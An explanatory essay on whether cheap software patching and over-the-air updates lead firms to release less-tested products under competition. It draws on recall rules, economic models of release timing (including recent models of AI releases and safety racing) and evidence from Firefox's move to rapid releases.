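# Does being able to patch software make it cheaper to ship unsafe products under competition?

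## Why a cheap fix encourages an early release

Firms can change software after they sell it. A carmaker can alter how a car brakes while it is parked at the owner's home, and an AI company can change a model that runs on its own computers between one question and the next. Because this makes mistakes cheaper to repair, a firm has less reason to spend a long time testing a product before selling it. It may then release sooner and with more faults, especially if a rival might release first. Whether that is bad depends on what the faults do to people before the firm repairs them, and on who bears the losses.

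### Patches, recalls and rollbacks

A patch is a change that removes a fault from software that users already have. Engineers often use the word more loosely. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patches to include changes that add new capabilities. An over-the-air update is a patch sent to a device wirelessly, with no visit to a workshop.

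A recall, in the legal sense, is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a free remedy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls in the United States. Under the rules in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency, write to the registered owners, and then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. Safety defects include a steering part that snaps, but not a broken air conditioner.

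A recall's free remedy can be a patch, so the same event can be both a recall and an over-the-air update. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) proposes calling these "virtual recalls", to distinguish them from "physical" ones, and rejects the idea that an easy fix means the fault was minor. US law also makes no exception for easy fixes. A carmaker that has already repaired its cars remotely must still mail the recall letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over the air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers*.

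A physical recall requires owners to book a visit to a dealer and leave the car with a mechanic, while a remote repair does not. The Conversation's *What are automotive over the air updates* notes that most recalls still need a visit because a part has to be mended or replaced. Many owners never go. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites a repair rate of 69% for passenger vehicles, which NHTSA reported in 2021. 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agency's recall summit, says that NHTSA oversaw nearly 900 recalls covering more than 29 million vehicles in 2025, and that about four in ten owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for skipping a repair. Smith expects completion to approach 100% with remote repair.

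A rollback returns a product to an earlier version because the new one does harm. Its great advantage over a patch is that nobody has to understand the fault first. The Google engineer Adrian Hilton writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017) that the company's rule is to roll back first and investigate afterward. Google's engineers had often seen fixes fail, or make things worse, because people had written and tested them under pressure. But if the new version has already changed the format of a database, the old version may not be able to read it, and a brand-new product has no sound earlier version to return to.

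### The case for shipping first

People who defend early release point out that waiting also harms people. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND, models US road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early release has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Early introduction saves more lives in the long run in every future modeled, and in most of them it also saves more in the near term. Part of the reason is that the cars improve with driving experience, so having more of them on the road speeds up the improvement.

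The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, because the early cars in the model are already safer than the drivers they replace and so improve safety from the first day. If a product is more dangerous than what it replaces, later versions have to prevent enough deaths to make up for the extra ones it causes early on. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right release date lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

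Another argument for shipping is that real use reveals faults that no amount of testing would. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) examined 567 bug reports from users of office, programming and web-publishing software, and analysed 119 of them in detail to find out why the developers had missed each fault. It found that better testing could hardly have helped in 70% of cases, because the fault appeared only under conditions that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory or had known about, or because it needed one particular combination of settings out of far too many to try. For example, no company can gather millions of viewers to test an online broadcast beforehand. Ordinary testing could have caught the other 30%. But the 70% doesn't measure how effective testing is, because the sample excludes faults that testers caught before release.

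Once a firm has written a patch, sending it to a million devices costs little more than sending it to one. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, bases its model on this fact and concludes that the larger the market, the more a vendor gains by selling a buggier product early and patching it later.

There is a good case for early release. A firm that tests for another year keeps a useful product from its customers, still misses many faults that users would have found in weeks, and avoids only repairs that would have cost it very little. Early release can even reduce the number of failures over a product's life. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2012 model with that result, in which the firm continues testing after release.

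### The exposure window

The weak point of the argument is the time before the repair. The exposure window runs from the release of a faulty product until users have a working fix installed. Bruce Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on computer security, described a "window of exposure" for security flaws, which stays open until the vendor has written a patch and the user has installed it. He thought of its size as the area under a curve, with time along the bottom and the danger at each moment (how many people know how to exploit the flaw) as the height. For a fault that does harm without any attacker, the height depends on how many people are using the product, and a rough formula will do:

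harm = risk per user per day × number of users × days until the fix works

The days divide into four stretches, and remote repair does not shorten them equally.

Somebody has to notice the fault. This can be quick when the failure is obvious, but Hilton describes an error that affects only users with an apostrophe in their name, which may not show in the overall figures until most of the service is running the new version. Gazzola and colleagues also describe silent failures, such as a flight simulator that is slightly wrong in a way only an expert would spot. Faults take even longer to notice when the signs are scattered injuries. NHTSA looks for trends in drivers' complaints, with no set number that triggers an investigation, and generally takes up to 12 months to resolve an investigation after opening it.

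Next, engineers have to find the cause, and they can get it wrong. In January 2023 Ford was on its third round of fixes for a reversing camera whose picture cut out, according to the engineering blog post *Potentially deadly automotive software*. The first recall left many cars faulty. In the second, Ford blamed a defective service tool for botched installations, but the problem came back. By then, drivers had crashed 17 times while reversing, with no reported injuries.

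According to Souppaya and Scarfone, writing and testing the fix takes days, weeks or months. The firm must again decide how much to test, as it did before release, but on a smaller scale. More testing leaves users exposed for longer, while less testing raises the odds that the patch itself breaks something. The last step is installation, where recalls that require a workshop visit lose much of their time and miss many cars. Security patches can also go uninstalled. Schneier mentions credit card thefts in early 2000 through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half before.

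Remote repair saves the most at this last stage. It can also help earlier if the firm can stop the harm before it understands the fault, by rolling back the software or disabling the feature. Smith expects carmakers to have to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to disable a defective feature, let it run in a reduced mode, or leave it on until a fix is ready. But remote repair doesn't help the firm notice the fault sooner unless the same connection also sends back reports of trouble.

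Even a quick patch only prevents future crashes. Harm such as a death or a leaked medical record is irreversible because it remains after the fault is fixed, and making the fix cheaper does not reduce it.

### A worked example

Suppose a carmaker could release a new model now or test it for three more months. All the numbers in this example are invented. Releasing early gains $20 million, both for the firm and for society. There is a 20% chance that the car has a fault that would kill 15 of its 1 million users before the firm fixed it, and the extra testing would catch that fault. Valuing each life at $13 million, the 15 deaths are a harm of $195 million. The firm pays a quarter of this, $48.75 million, through the courts or in lost sales, and the victims and their families bear the rest.

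A fault's private cost is the cost to the firm, and its social cost is the cost to everyone, including the firm. Compensation only moves money from the firm to the families, so the social cost counts the $195 million once. Multiplying each cost by the 20% chance gives the expected cost, which the firm can compare with the $20 million.

If the only remedy is a workshop recall at $150 million, the expected private cost is

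0.2 × ($48.75m + $150m) = $39.75m

This is more than $20 million, so the firm waits. If a $2 million patch will do instead, the expected private cost is

0.2 × ($48.75m + $2m) = $10.15m

and the firm ships. The expected social cost with the patch is

0.2 × ($195m + $2m) = $39.4m

so it should have waited. The early release leaves the firm $9.85 million better off on average and society as a whole $19.4 million worse off.

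If there are 3 deaths instead of 15 and nothing else changes, the expected social cost with the patch falls to 0.2 × ($39m + $2m) = $8.2 million, and shipping early is right. It would have been wrong with a workshop recall, so in this case the cheap fix has the benefit its defenders hope for, and people get a useful product three months sooner.

| Deaths if the fault exists | Remedy | Expected private cost | Expected social cost | Firm's choice | Best for society |
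|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Workshop recall | $39.75m | $69.0m | Wait | Wait |
| 15 | Patch | $10.15m | $39.4m | Ship | Wait |
| 3 | Workshop recall | $31.95m | $37.8m | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | Patch | $2.35m | $8.2m | Ship | Ship |

In the first row, the firm waits because a recall has an expected cost of $30 million, which would be enough to make it wait even if the fault killed nobody. That cost incidentally protects users, and the cheap patch removes the protection. With the patch, the firm ships early whenever the fault would kill 30 people or fewer, but early release is better for society only when the fault would kill 7 or fewer. If the fault would kill between 8 and 30 people, the firm ships a product it should hold back. If the firm paid for the whole harm, its limit would also be 7, and the cheap patch would not lead it to release too early.

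The value of a life and the price of the recall are both realistic. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) puts a dollar value on preventing one death when it assesses regulations. The latest update to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets that value at $14.2 million for 2025. The recall comes to $150 a car. By comparison, Sibros' *Leveraging OTA to Solve Recalls and Save Lives* (2022) estimates the cost of a Kia recall, in which 128,280 cars needed a software update at the dealer, at $38.5 million, or about $300 a car, though Sibros sells remote-update software and has an interest in a high estimate.

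Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that three months of testing would have caught the fault. If testing had only a 30% chance of catching it (the share of escaped faults that Gazzola and colleagues attribute to poor testing), waiting would prevent only 30% of the expected loss, about $11.8 million, and shipping early would be right even with 15 deaths. The second is that the fault kills 15 people whether the remedy is a patch or a recall. A patch that arrived fast enough to limit the deaths to 7 would cut the expected social cost to $18.6 million, just under the gain from shipping. A firm defending an early release therefore has to show that more testing would have found little or that it can patch the fault quickly, and the patch's low cost to the firm doesn't establish either.

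A rival makes waiting more expensive. Say that a competitor would use the three months to take customers worth $25 million in profit. The firm now gains $45 million by shipping early, more than the $39.75 million cost of the workshop recall, so the recall no longer deters it. With the patch, it would ship a product whose fault might kill as many as 68 people. Society's gain from the early release barely changes, because most of the profit the firm would have lost by waiting would have gone to its competitor. In a 2003 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues found a similar effect in a formal model of two competing sellers. In their model, the firm whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and then spends more on patching.

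## Economic models of selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* models a software firm that has to decide when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterward. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. But under competition, the firm with the more valued product releases earlier, and with more bugs, than a monopolist would. The monopoly result goes against the view that patching makes firms careless, but whether it is reassuring depends on who the bugs harm.

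### The release date and the patch budget

A firm that tests longer removes more bugs, but its customers get less time with the product before something newer replaces it. Many earlier models of software release left out demand and calculated the release date that minimised the firm's maintenance costs. August and Niculescu (2013) explain in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that *Sell First, Fix Later* instead makes total sales depend on both the release date and the amount of patching.

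A simplified sketch shows how the trade-off works. The equations are not the paper's own, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a firm has N customers, and that each gets s dollars of value from every month of use until the product becomes obsolete in month T. The firm tests for t months, each month of testing removes a fraction λ of the remaining bugs, and b bugs are left at release. The firm then fixes a share p of them, at a total cost F(p) that is the same however many customers it has. Each bug costs a customer k dollars before the patch arrives, and another h dollars afterward if the firm never fixes it. If customers know all this and pay what the product is worth to them, then

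profit = N × [s(T − t) − b(k + h(1 − p))] − F(p)

One more month of testing costs each customer s dollars of use and spares them the harm from λb bugs. The best time to release is when these are equal:

s = λb(k + h(1 − p))

The firm should also keep raising its patch budget until the gain to all its customers from fixing a slightly larger share of the bugs equals the extra cost of doing so, F′(p):

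N × h × b = F′(p)

The number of customers appears only in the last equation. A firm with a larger market gains more from each patch but pays the same for it, so it fixes a larger share of its bugs. Each bug then does less harm over the product's life, so by the release equation the firm can profitably release with more bugs. More bugs at release make patching more worthwhile, so the two decisions reinforce each other. The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* calls them "strategic complements".

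A manufacturer of physical goods has to repair each one separately, so the cost of repairs grows with N. N then cancels out of the equation, and market size no longer affects quality. This matches the paper's contrast between software and physical goods. The paper also finds that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases with more bugs than a physical-goods monopolist and spends more on support later.

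Say that a month of use is worth $2, testing removes bugs at a rate of 10% a month, and each bug costs a customer 1 cent before the patch and 4 cents after it. A firm that can't patch releases when 400 bugs are left. A firm that can fix three quarters of its bugs after release does so when 1,000 are left, about nine months earlier. Each customer loses $20 to bugs in both cases, but the customers of the second firm also get nine more months of use, worth about $18. This is the attractive side of selling first and fixing later. (The sketch leaves out testers' wages. A larger market spreads those more thinly too, which would favor longer testing.)

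August and Niculescu add another advantage of a large market, which is that the users do some of the testing. In their model, the rate at which anyone discovers new bugs is

bugs found per month = detection rate × bugs not yet found

Before release, the detection rate depends only on the firm's own testers. After release, it is the number of users times the share who send error reports times how much each reporter contributes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. But the bugs also hurt these users, and in the model the firm's cost from lost goodwill is proportional to the number of bugs times the number of users. More error reporting can even favor a later release if handling reports is expensive compared with losing goodwill and the firm's development process is poorly controlled.

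### Why a monopolist may wait too long

The firm in the sketch collects the full value of its product, so it chooses what its customers would choose. An ordinary monopolist sets a price that is too high for some people who would have benefited, so it sells fewer copies than would be best for society. With fewer customers to share the cost, it spends less on patches and has to release a more finished product later. This is probably why the paper gets its first result, which it derives from the effect of market size.

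If the result is right, a regulator would do harm by forcing a software monopolist to test for longer. Society would be better off if the monopolist released a buggier product sooner and spent more on patches. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, cheap patches led the carmaker to ship when it should have waited.

Competition could then be an improvement. Customers of the better firm get a product that is worse on the day of release, but they get it sooner and with more support afterward. Still, depending on how much earlier the firm releases than a monopolist would, competition might bring the release closer to the best date for society or make it much too early.

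### Harm that does not reduce sales

The carmaker and the monopolist differ mainly in how much of the harm they pay for. The carmaker paid for a quarter of it, while the monopolist in the sketch bears the whole loss, because every dollar that a bug costs a customer lowers what the customer will pay. The monopolist therefore has no reason to release too early. A model in which bugs reduce the firm's sales works in much the same way. August and Niculescu describe this mechanism in real software, where users bear the losses from attacks and crashes until the bugs are fixed, and the firm then loses goodwill and gains users more slowly.

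A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty software can't punish the carmaker by refusing to buy its product. A patient whose records leak from a hospital's database can't punish the software's maker that way either, because the hospital chose the software. In the sketch, suppose that the 1 cent of harm each bug does before the patch now falls on people who aren't customers, so the firm ignores it. Without patching, the firm releases with 500 bugs and outsiders lose $5 for every customer, while with patching it releases with 2,000 bugs and they lose $20. The number of bugs that is best for everyone together is still 1,000. By releasing with 2,000 instead, the firm gives each customer about seven more months of use, worth $14, but causes $20 of extra harm. Patching therefore quadruples the losses of people who had no say in the purchase, and the first result of *Sell First, Fix Later* no longer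 holds if such losses are large enough.

If harm is irreversible but customers bear it and know about it, the ability to patch barely changes the release date. Swapping the two costs in the sketch means that each bug does 4 cents of permanent damage before the patch and only 1 cent after it. A firm that can fix three quarters of its bugs then releases with about 470 of them, compared with 400 if it couldn't patch at all. The difference is small because patching can't undo most of the harm, and customers would pay much less for a product with more bugs. Irreversible harm therefore leads to early releases mainly when someone else bears it, or when buyers don't expect it.

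Buyers often don't know how secure a product is, because security is hard to judge from outside. In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) gives poor information as one reason that people stay loyal to a web browser regardless of its security. If customers can't tell a product with 400 flaws from one with 1,000, a firm loses few sales by releasing the one with 1,000.

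When fewer customers install a patch, its benefit falls just as it would if the patch fixed fewer bugs. If only half of customers install the fixes in the original example, and everyone expects this, the firm should release with about 570 bugs instead of 1,000. It has a reason to do so only if customers blame it for the bugs they leave unpatched. In *Internet Security Vulnerability Disclosure and Software Provision*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal treat installation as the customer's decision, separate from the firm's decisions about quality, price and whether to announce flaws. Announcing a security flaw helps customers who install the fix, but it can also show attackers how to harm those who don't.

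Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, put slow uptake into a simple formula. The damage from an attack after a patch ships is

damage = full damage × (1 − share of systems patched)

and the patched share grows steadily from zero. If 5% of systems install the fix each day, the last one is safe after 20 days, and the total exposure over that time equals about 10 days with no patch at all. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

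Automatic installation is the obvious remedy, but some customers have good reason to control when they patch, since patches are sometimes unstable and can crash a computer. August, Dao and Kim study a market in which customers can pay a different price if they give up that control to the vendor. Automation can also fail to reach everyone. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Google followed more than 750,000 container images, the packages in which companies deploy cloud software, over six years. Known flaws stayed exposed for weeks and sometimes permanently, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD study cloud computing security patches often go unused*. Some of the delays occurred even when automatic patching worked as intended.

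### When the vendor runs the software

Customers don't have to install patches if the vendor runs the software on its own computers and they use it over the internet. Economists call this software as a service, and hosted AI models work the same way. The vendor also pays more of the cost of defects, because it has to keep the system running. The first change might make the software safer by shortening the time customers are exposed to a defect, and the second by giving the vendor a stronger reason to test.

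*Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares a vendor that runs its software for customers with one whose customers install and run it themselves. Each vendor chooses when to release and what proportion of the defects to fix. The vendor that runs the software releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit, even though defects cost it more.

One possible explanation is that each month on the market is worth more to a vendor that runs the software itself. Delay then costs the vendor more, and this can outweigh the higher cost of defects. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the common liability argument that a firm will be more careful if it pays for more of the harm. That argument works if nothing else changes, as in the carmaker example, but moving software onto the vendor's computers changes how the vendor earns money as well as who pays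 for its mistakes.

In the same model, the number of defects left after patching may be below the efficient number even when the vendor runs the software, so more defects aren't necessarily too many. The monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later* is similarly overcautious, and both results raise the same question about outsiders. This model divides the costs of defects between the vendor and its users. If a defect in an online service exposes a stranger's data, that person's loss must also be counted to judge whether the remaining number of defects is efficient.

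### Whether rivals speed up repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that the better of two competing firms will spend more on patching. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind in data on a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003. One security flaw often affects products from several vendors, for example because the products share code. The researchers compared how long vendors took to release a patch when a flaw affected many vendors and when it affected few.

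They separated two kinds of pressure to patch. Vendors in the same market compete for customers, who can see which vendor fixed the flaw first. Vendors in different markets don't compete, but one vendor's patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against the others. Both kinds of pressure made vendors patch faster.

An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimates the size of the effects. Competition for customers led vendors to release patches 52 days earlier on average, and the threat of disclosure led them to do so about 24 days earlier. Vendors with larger sales also released patches sooner, by about 2.5 days for every 10% increase in sales. This fits the theory that a fixed patching cost is easier to justify in a large market.

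Jo studied 586 flaws that web browser makers discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016, and found that the makers patched flaws sooner after discovery when fewer firms held more of the market. The effect was weaker for dominant firms, and the more dominant a firm was, the slower it patched.

Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from the traffic, mostly through search advertising. Jo's model divides the users who are willing to switch according to each browser's relative security. With n equal firms, each one invests in a level of security

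security = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ sets the cost of security. If nobody is loyal and a/φ is 1, security is 0.5 with two firms, 0.43 with four and 0.3 with ten. Each firm in a crowded market wins fewer users by improving, so it invests less. A monopolist invests nothing, because it has every user already.

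The studies measure competition differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues looked at vendors with the same flaw, where a slow vendor compares badly with a fast one and may be in danger once the faster vendor releases its patch. Jo looked at concentration in a single market, browsers, whether or not the products shared flaws. It is quite possible that a rival with the same flaw makes a firm hurry, while a larger number of rivals makes it invest less overall.

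Factors other than competition also affect how quickly vendors release patches. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors responded faster under pressure from legislation, and that they patched flaws that could leak or corrupt data sooner than flaws that could only make a system unavailable.

### Quality on the day of release

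Patch speed doesn't show how carefully a firm prepared its product for release. Studies of patch speed begin when someone finds a flaw. They can show that competition shortens part of the time users are exposed, but not whether it leads firms to release products with more flaws. The 52 days could even be part of the problem, if competing firms patch faster because they release sooner.

A direct test would compare products at launch before and after remote patching became possible. Video games look like a good case, because console makers once sold games that nobody could change and later connected their consoles to the internet. Cars are another, since some manufacturers introduced over-the-air updates years before others. None of the studies above makes this comparison. In *Patching Our Way To Lower Quality Software*, the software tester Neil Studd (2023) raises the question for games and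 mobile apps, where "we'll fix it later" has become a familiar attitude and players increasingly accept release-day patches. He gives a practitioner's view and does not measure the effect.

Such a test would also be hard to interpret, because products have changed in other ways. August and Niculescu report that Windows grew from 16 million lines of code in NT 4.0 to 50 million in Vista, and a later product might have more bugs because it is larger. Counting bugs per line of code helps, but that rate also depends heavily on how a firm works. The same paper cites an average of 7.5 defects per thousand lines at organizations with the least mature development processes, and 1.05 at those with the most mature. A convincing study would have to follow similar products from the same firms, some patchable and some not, and count serious faults before the first patch. Without such a study, the claim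 that patching lowers quality at launch rests on the logic of the models and on particular cases.

### Models of AI releases

Economists have recently begun to model the release of AI systems, but they tend to treat cheap correction and lasting harm separately. They start from the idea that waiting is more valuable when a decision can't be reversed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding whether to deploy AI now, run a small trial or wait. Rapid progress can justify more trials without justifying a commitment that is hard to undo. A company that expects to be able to patch its product treats a full release more like a trial, which is reasonable if only the company's own losses count, as they do in the model.

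*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) comes closest to modeling how AI companies sell first and fix later. In its model, a company can make a cheap, reversible patch or a "pivot", such as moving to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The company acts when the condition of its product and reputation, which only it can observe, reaches certain limits. This produces quiet periods, bursts of patches and occasional pivots.

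The company in Buhai's model also decides how often to publish information about performance and safety, and it does best to go quiet just before a major release. Lost goodwill can discipline a firm only if the public learns about the faults, and here the firm controls much of what the public learns. The company's payoff depends on its own condition and on public beliefs, so it takes harm to outsiders into account only if that harm affects one of the two.

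Landolt and colleagues do model harm to others, in the form of cyberattacks. An AI company chooses whether to give a new model to defenders before everyone else. Releasing it to both sides at once doesn't help defenders, because attackers still need less time. They only need a working exploit, while defenders must write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Giving defenders a period of early access is best for both them and the company. But the company's payoff is defined as the defenders' welfare minus the cost of delay, so the company cares about the harm by assumption. A company that cared only about its revenue would still bear the cost of delay but get much less of the benefit.

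*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) addresses a related question about open weights, where the developer can't recall the model. The benefit of withholding a model from the public depends on how soon attackers could get a substitute and how quickly defenders could use the extra time.

Other models include competing firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar result in this literature and tries to measure how much of the pressure to race comes from competition, how much from impatience, and how much from each firm ignoring the danger to others.

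*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay risky until safety research catches up. The firms race when the risk is low, the leader holds back when it is high, and either outcome can last when it is in between.

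Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if

effective risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits grow at 4% a year when both race and safety research moves at half the top speed, pacing is better for the firms only when the risk is at least 2% a year. The condition doesn't depend on how many people the disaster would hurt, because each firm counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted some of society's losses. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

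## Rapid release in browsers and apps

Mozilla released Firefox 4 in March 2011, 14 months after Firefox 3.6. It now plans a new version every two weeks. Other browser makers have also sped up their releases, partly in response to one another. Mozilla publishes its code, bug reports and crash reports, so researchers could compare Firefox before and after it moved to faster releases. Browsers therefore provide some of the best evidence on how faster releases affect quality, although a browser fault usually does far less damage than a fault in a car.

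### From yearly releases to a new version every two weeks

In July 2010 Google began moving Chrome from a new version roughly every three months to one every six weeks. Chromium Blog's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010) compared the new schedule to trains that leave on time, and the old one to taxis. Under the old schedule, engineers with an unfinished feature could rush to complete it, delay the whole release, or leave the feature out for another three months. The new schedule let them move it to the next release, six weeks later.

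Mozilla switched Firefox to a six-week release cycle in 2011, partly to compete with Chrome, which was taking its users, according to Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012). Many companies stayed on old versions because they had no time to test each new one with their own systems, so Mozilla created an edition for them that changed less often. Firms that run software on their own servers could release updates even faster. For example, Amazon changed its software every 11.6 seconds on average in 2011.

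Facebook's motto was "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. In 2014 he replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infrastructure", explaining that engineers had been gaining time by moving fast but losing it again when they stopped to fix bugs. Facebook kept releasing changes quickly, and by 2017 it was updating its website every few hours, with each update going first to employees, then to 2% of the live service, and then to everyone.

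Firefox moved to a four-week release cycle in 2020, and Chrome did the same in 2021. Mason and Ravichandran's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (March 2026) announced that Google would halve Chrome's interval to two weeks. Edge and Firefox made the same change before Chrome did on September 8. Thurrott's *Microsoft Edge is Moving to a 2-Week Release Cycle in August* describes Microsoft's decision as following Google's lead. TechSpot reports that Mozilla calls its own change an "experiment".

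Fear of losing customers doesn't explain all of this. Google moved first, when Chrome had just under 69% of desktop browsing, according to heise's *Google shortens Chrome browser release cycle from four to two weeks*. In Jo's model, a firm that dominant has little reason to hurry. But Chrome's code is largely public, so attackers can read a security fix before users receive it. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) say in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that shortening this gap was a main reason for the new cycle. Edge shares much of Chrome's code, so a fix that Google publishes can also reveal a flaw in Microsoft's browser. Arora and colleagues found that this kind of threat made vendors patch sooner.

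Frequent releases can also make firms more willing to wait. In the earlier worked example, three more months of testing cost the carmaker $20 million. If it could hold back one doubtful feature for two weeks, it would lose only about $3 million at the same rate. Shipping the fault and patching it has an expected cost of $10.15 million, so the carmaker would wait if two weeks were long enough to find the fault. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post by someone involved in Mozilla's security reviews, describes this effect at Firefox, where developers felt less pressure to push in half-finished features before a deadline.

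A six-week release cycle can allow more than six weeks of work and testing for each version. In 2011 each Firefox version spent six weeks in each of three preliminary stages, so a new feature typically took about 18 weeks to reach the public. Mozilla could still release every six weeks because it had several versions in progress at once.

### How firms limit the damage from a bad release

Mozilla runs thousands of automated tests whenever a programmer submits a change, then releases the change to larger and larger groups of people. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) describes a system in which about 100,000 people used the nightly version, 1 million the next one, 10 million the beta and more than 100 million the finished browser. When a version crashed, a built-in tool could send Mozilla a report of what the program had been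 doing. Mozilla's servers grouped similar crashes and ranked them by frequency, so engineers could see which fault to fix first.

In a staged rollout, the firm also releases the final version gradually. Apple lets app developers send an automatic update to 1% of users on the first day, 2% on the second, and so on until it reaches everyone on the seventh. Developers can pause the rollout if they see a problem.

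A feature switch lets a firm ship a new feature turned off, turn it on for a few users through a setting on its servers, and turn it off again if it causes problems. This is especially useful on phones, because an app developer who wants to undo an update usually has to publish another one and wait for people to install it, while a website's owner can roll back its own servers in minutes.

Suppose that an app has 10 million users, and a new version deletes the photos of 1 in every 1,000 users each day. The firm needs 100 complaints to distinguish the fault from the usual background of grumbles, and then a day to withdraw the version. If everyone who loses photos complains at once,

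users harmed = 100 + (users with the new version × 1/1,000 × 1 day)

With a full release, the firm gets its 100 complaints within 15 minutes, but another 10,000 people lose their photos before it can withdraw the version. With a 1% first stage, only 100,000 people have the new version. The complaints take a day to arrive, but only another 100 people lose their photos on the second day, bringing the total to 200 instead of 10,100.

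A staged release prevents harm only during the time the firm takes to react. The 100 people who reveal the fault lose their photos either way, and a small first stage takes longer to reveal it. That delay matters a great deal for rare, serious faults. Suppose instead that the new version seriously injures one user in a million each day. A full release would injure 10 people a day on average, while a 1% stage would injure one person every 10 days. If the stage lasts two days, there is an 82% chance that nobody gets hurt, in which case the firm sends the dangerous version to everyone. The firm would have to stay at 1% for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, and one injury might not be enough to identify the cause.

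Harm that appears late causes the same problem. If a fault leaks passwords that criminals use three months later, the firm will not see the harm during a week of staged release. Firms also sometimes skip the stages, as the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Firefox before and after the change

Khomh and colleagues compared 25 slow-cycle versions of Firefox from 2010 and 2011 with 11 fast-cycle ones, counting small patch releases as versions. They used automatic crash reports and the bug reports linked to them. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues looked at 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012. In *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues followed 72,114 bug fixes and improvements from the first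 report to the release that contained them.

| Median | Slow cycle | Fast cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | Khomh and colleagues |
| Time to fix a crash-related bug after release | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
| Test runs per day | 51 | 127 | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| Wait between a fix and its release | 54 days | 104 days | da Costa and colleagues |

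The fast versions had about as many crashes a day as the slow ones, and about as many new crash-related bugs for each day they were current. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 11 fast versions, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

The running times come only from sessions that ended in a crash, so they show that Firefox crashed sooner when it did crash, not that it usually crashed within minutes. Faster release may not have caused the drop. One of the two Mozilla engineers who replied to Khomh and colleagues pointed out that it came around the release of Firefox 4, when the company was changing many other things. Mozilla was also merging work from about 30 parallel projects, and the engineers thought many bugs came from the merging.

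Testing changed more clearly. Under rapid release, Mozilla's testers ran more tests a day but chose them from a much narrower range. They used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4 and its patches, compared with about 100 on Firefox 12. The number of people who recorded tests fell from 6,010 for the slow-release versions to 105 for the rapid-release ones, although the slow-release versions covered a much longer period. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate, and it had automated some of the checks that disappeared from the records.

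The Mozilla tester whom Mäntylä and colleagues interviewed thought the narrow focus was a great strength because the team could examine the riskiest areas in depth. But with fewer volunteers, Mozilla often learned of problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". This is fairly direct evidence that Mozilla shifted some of its testing to customers.

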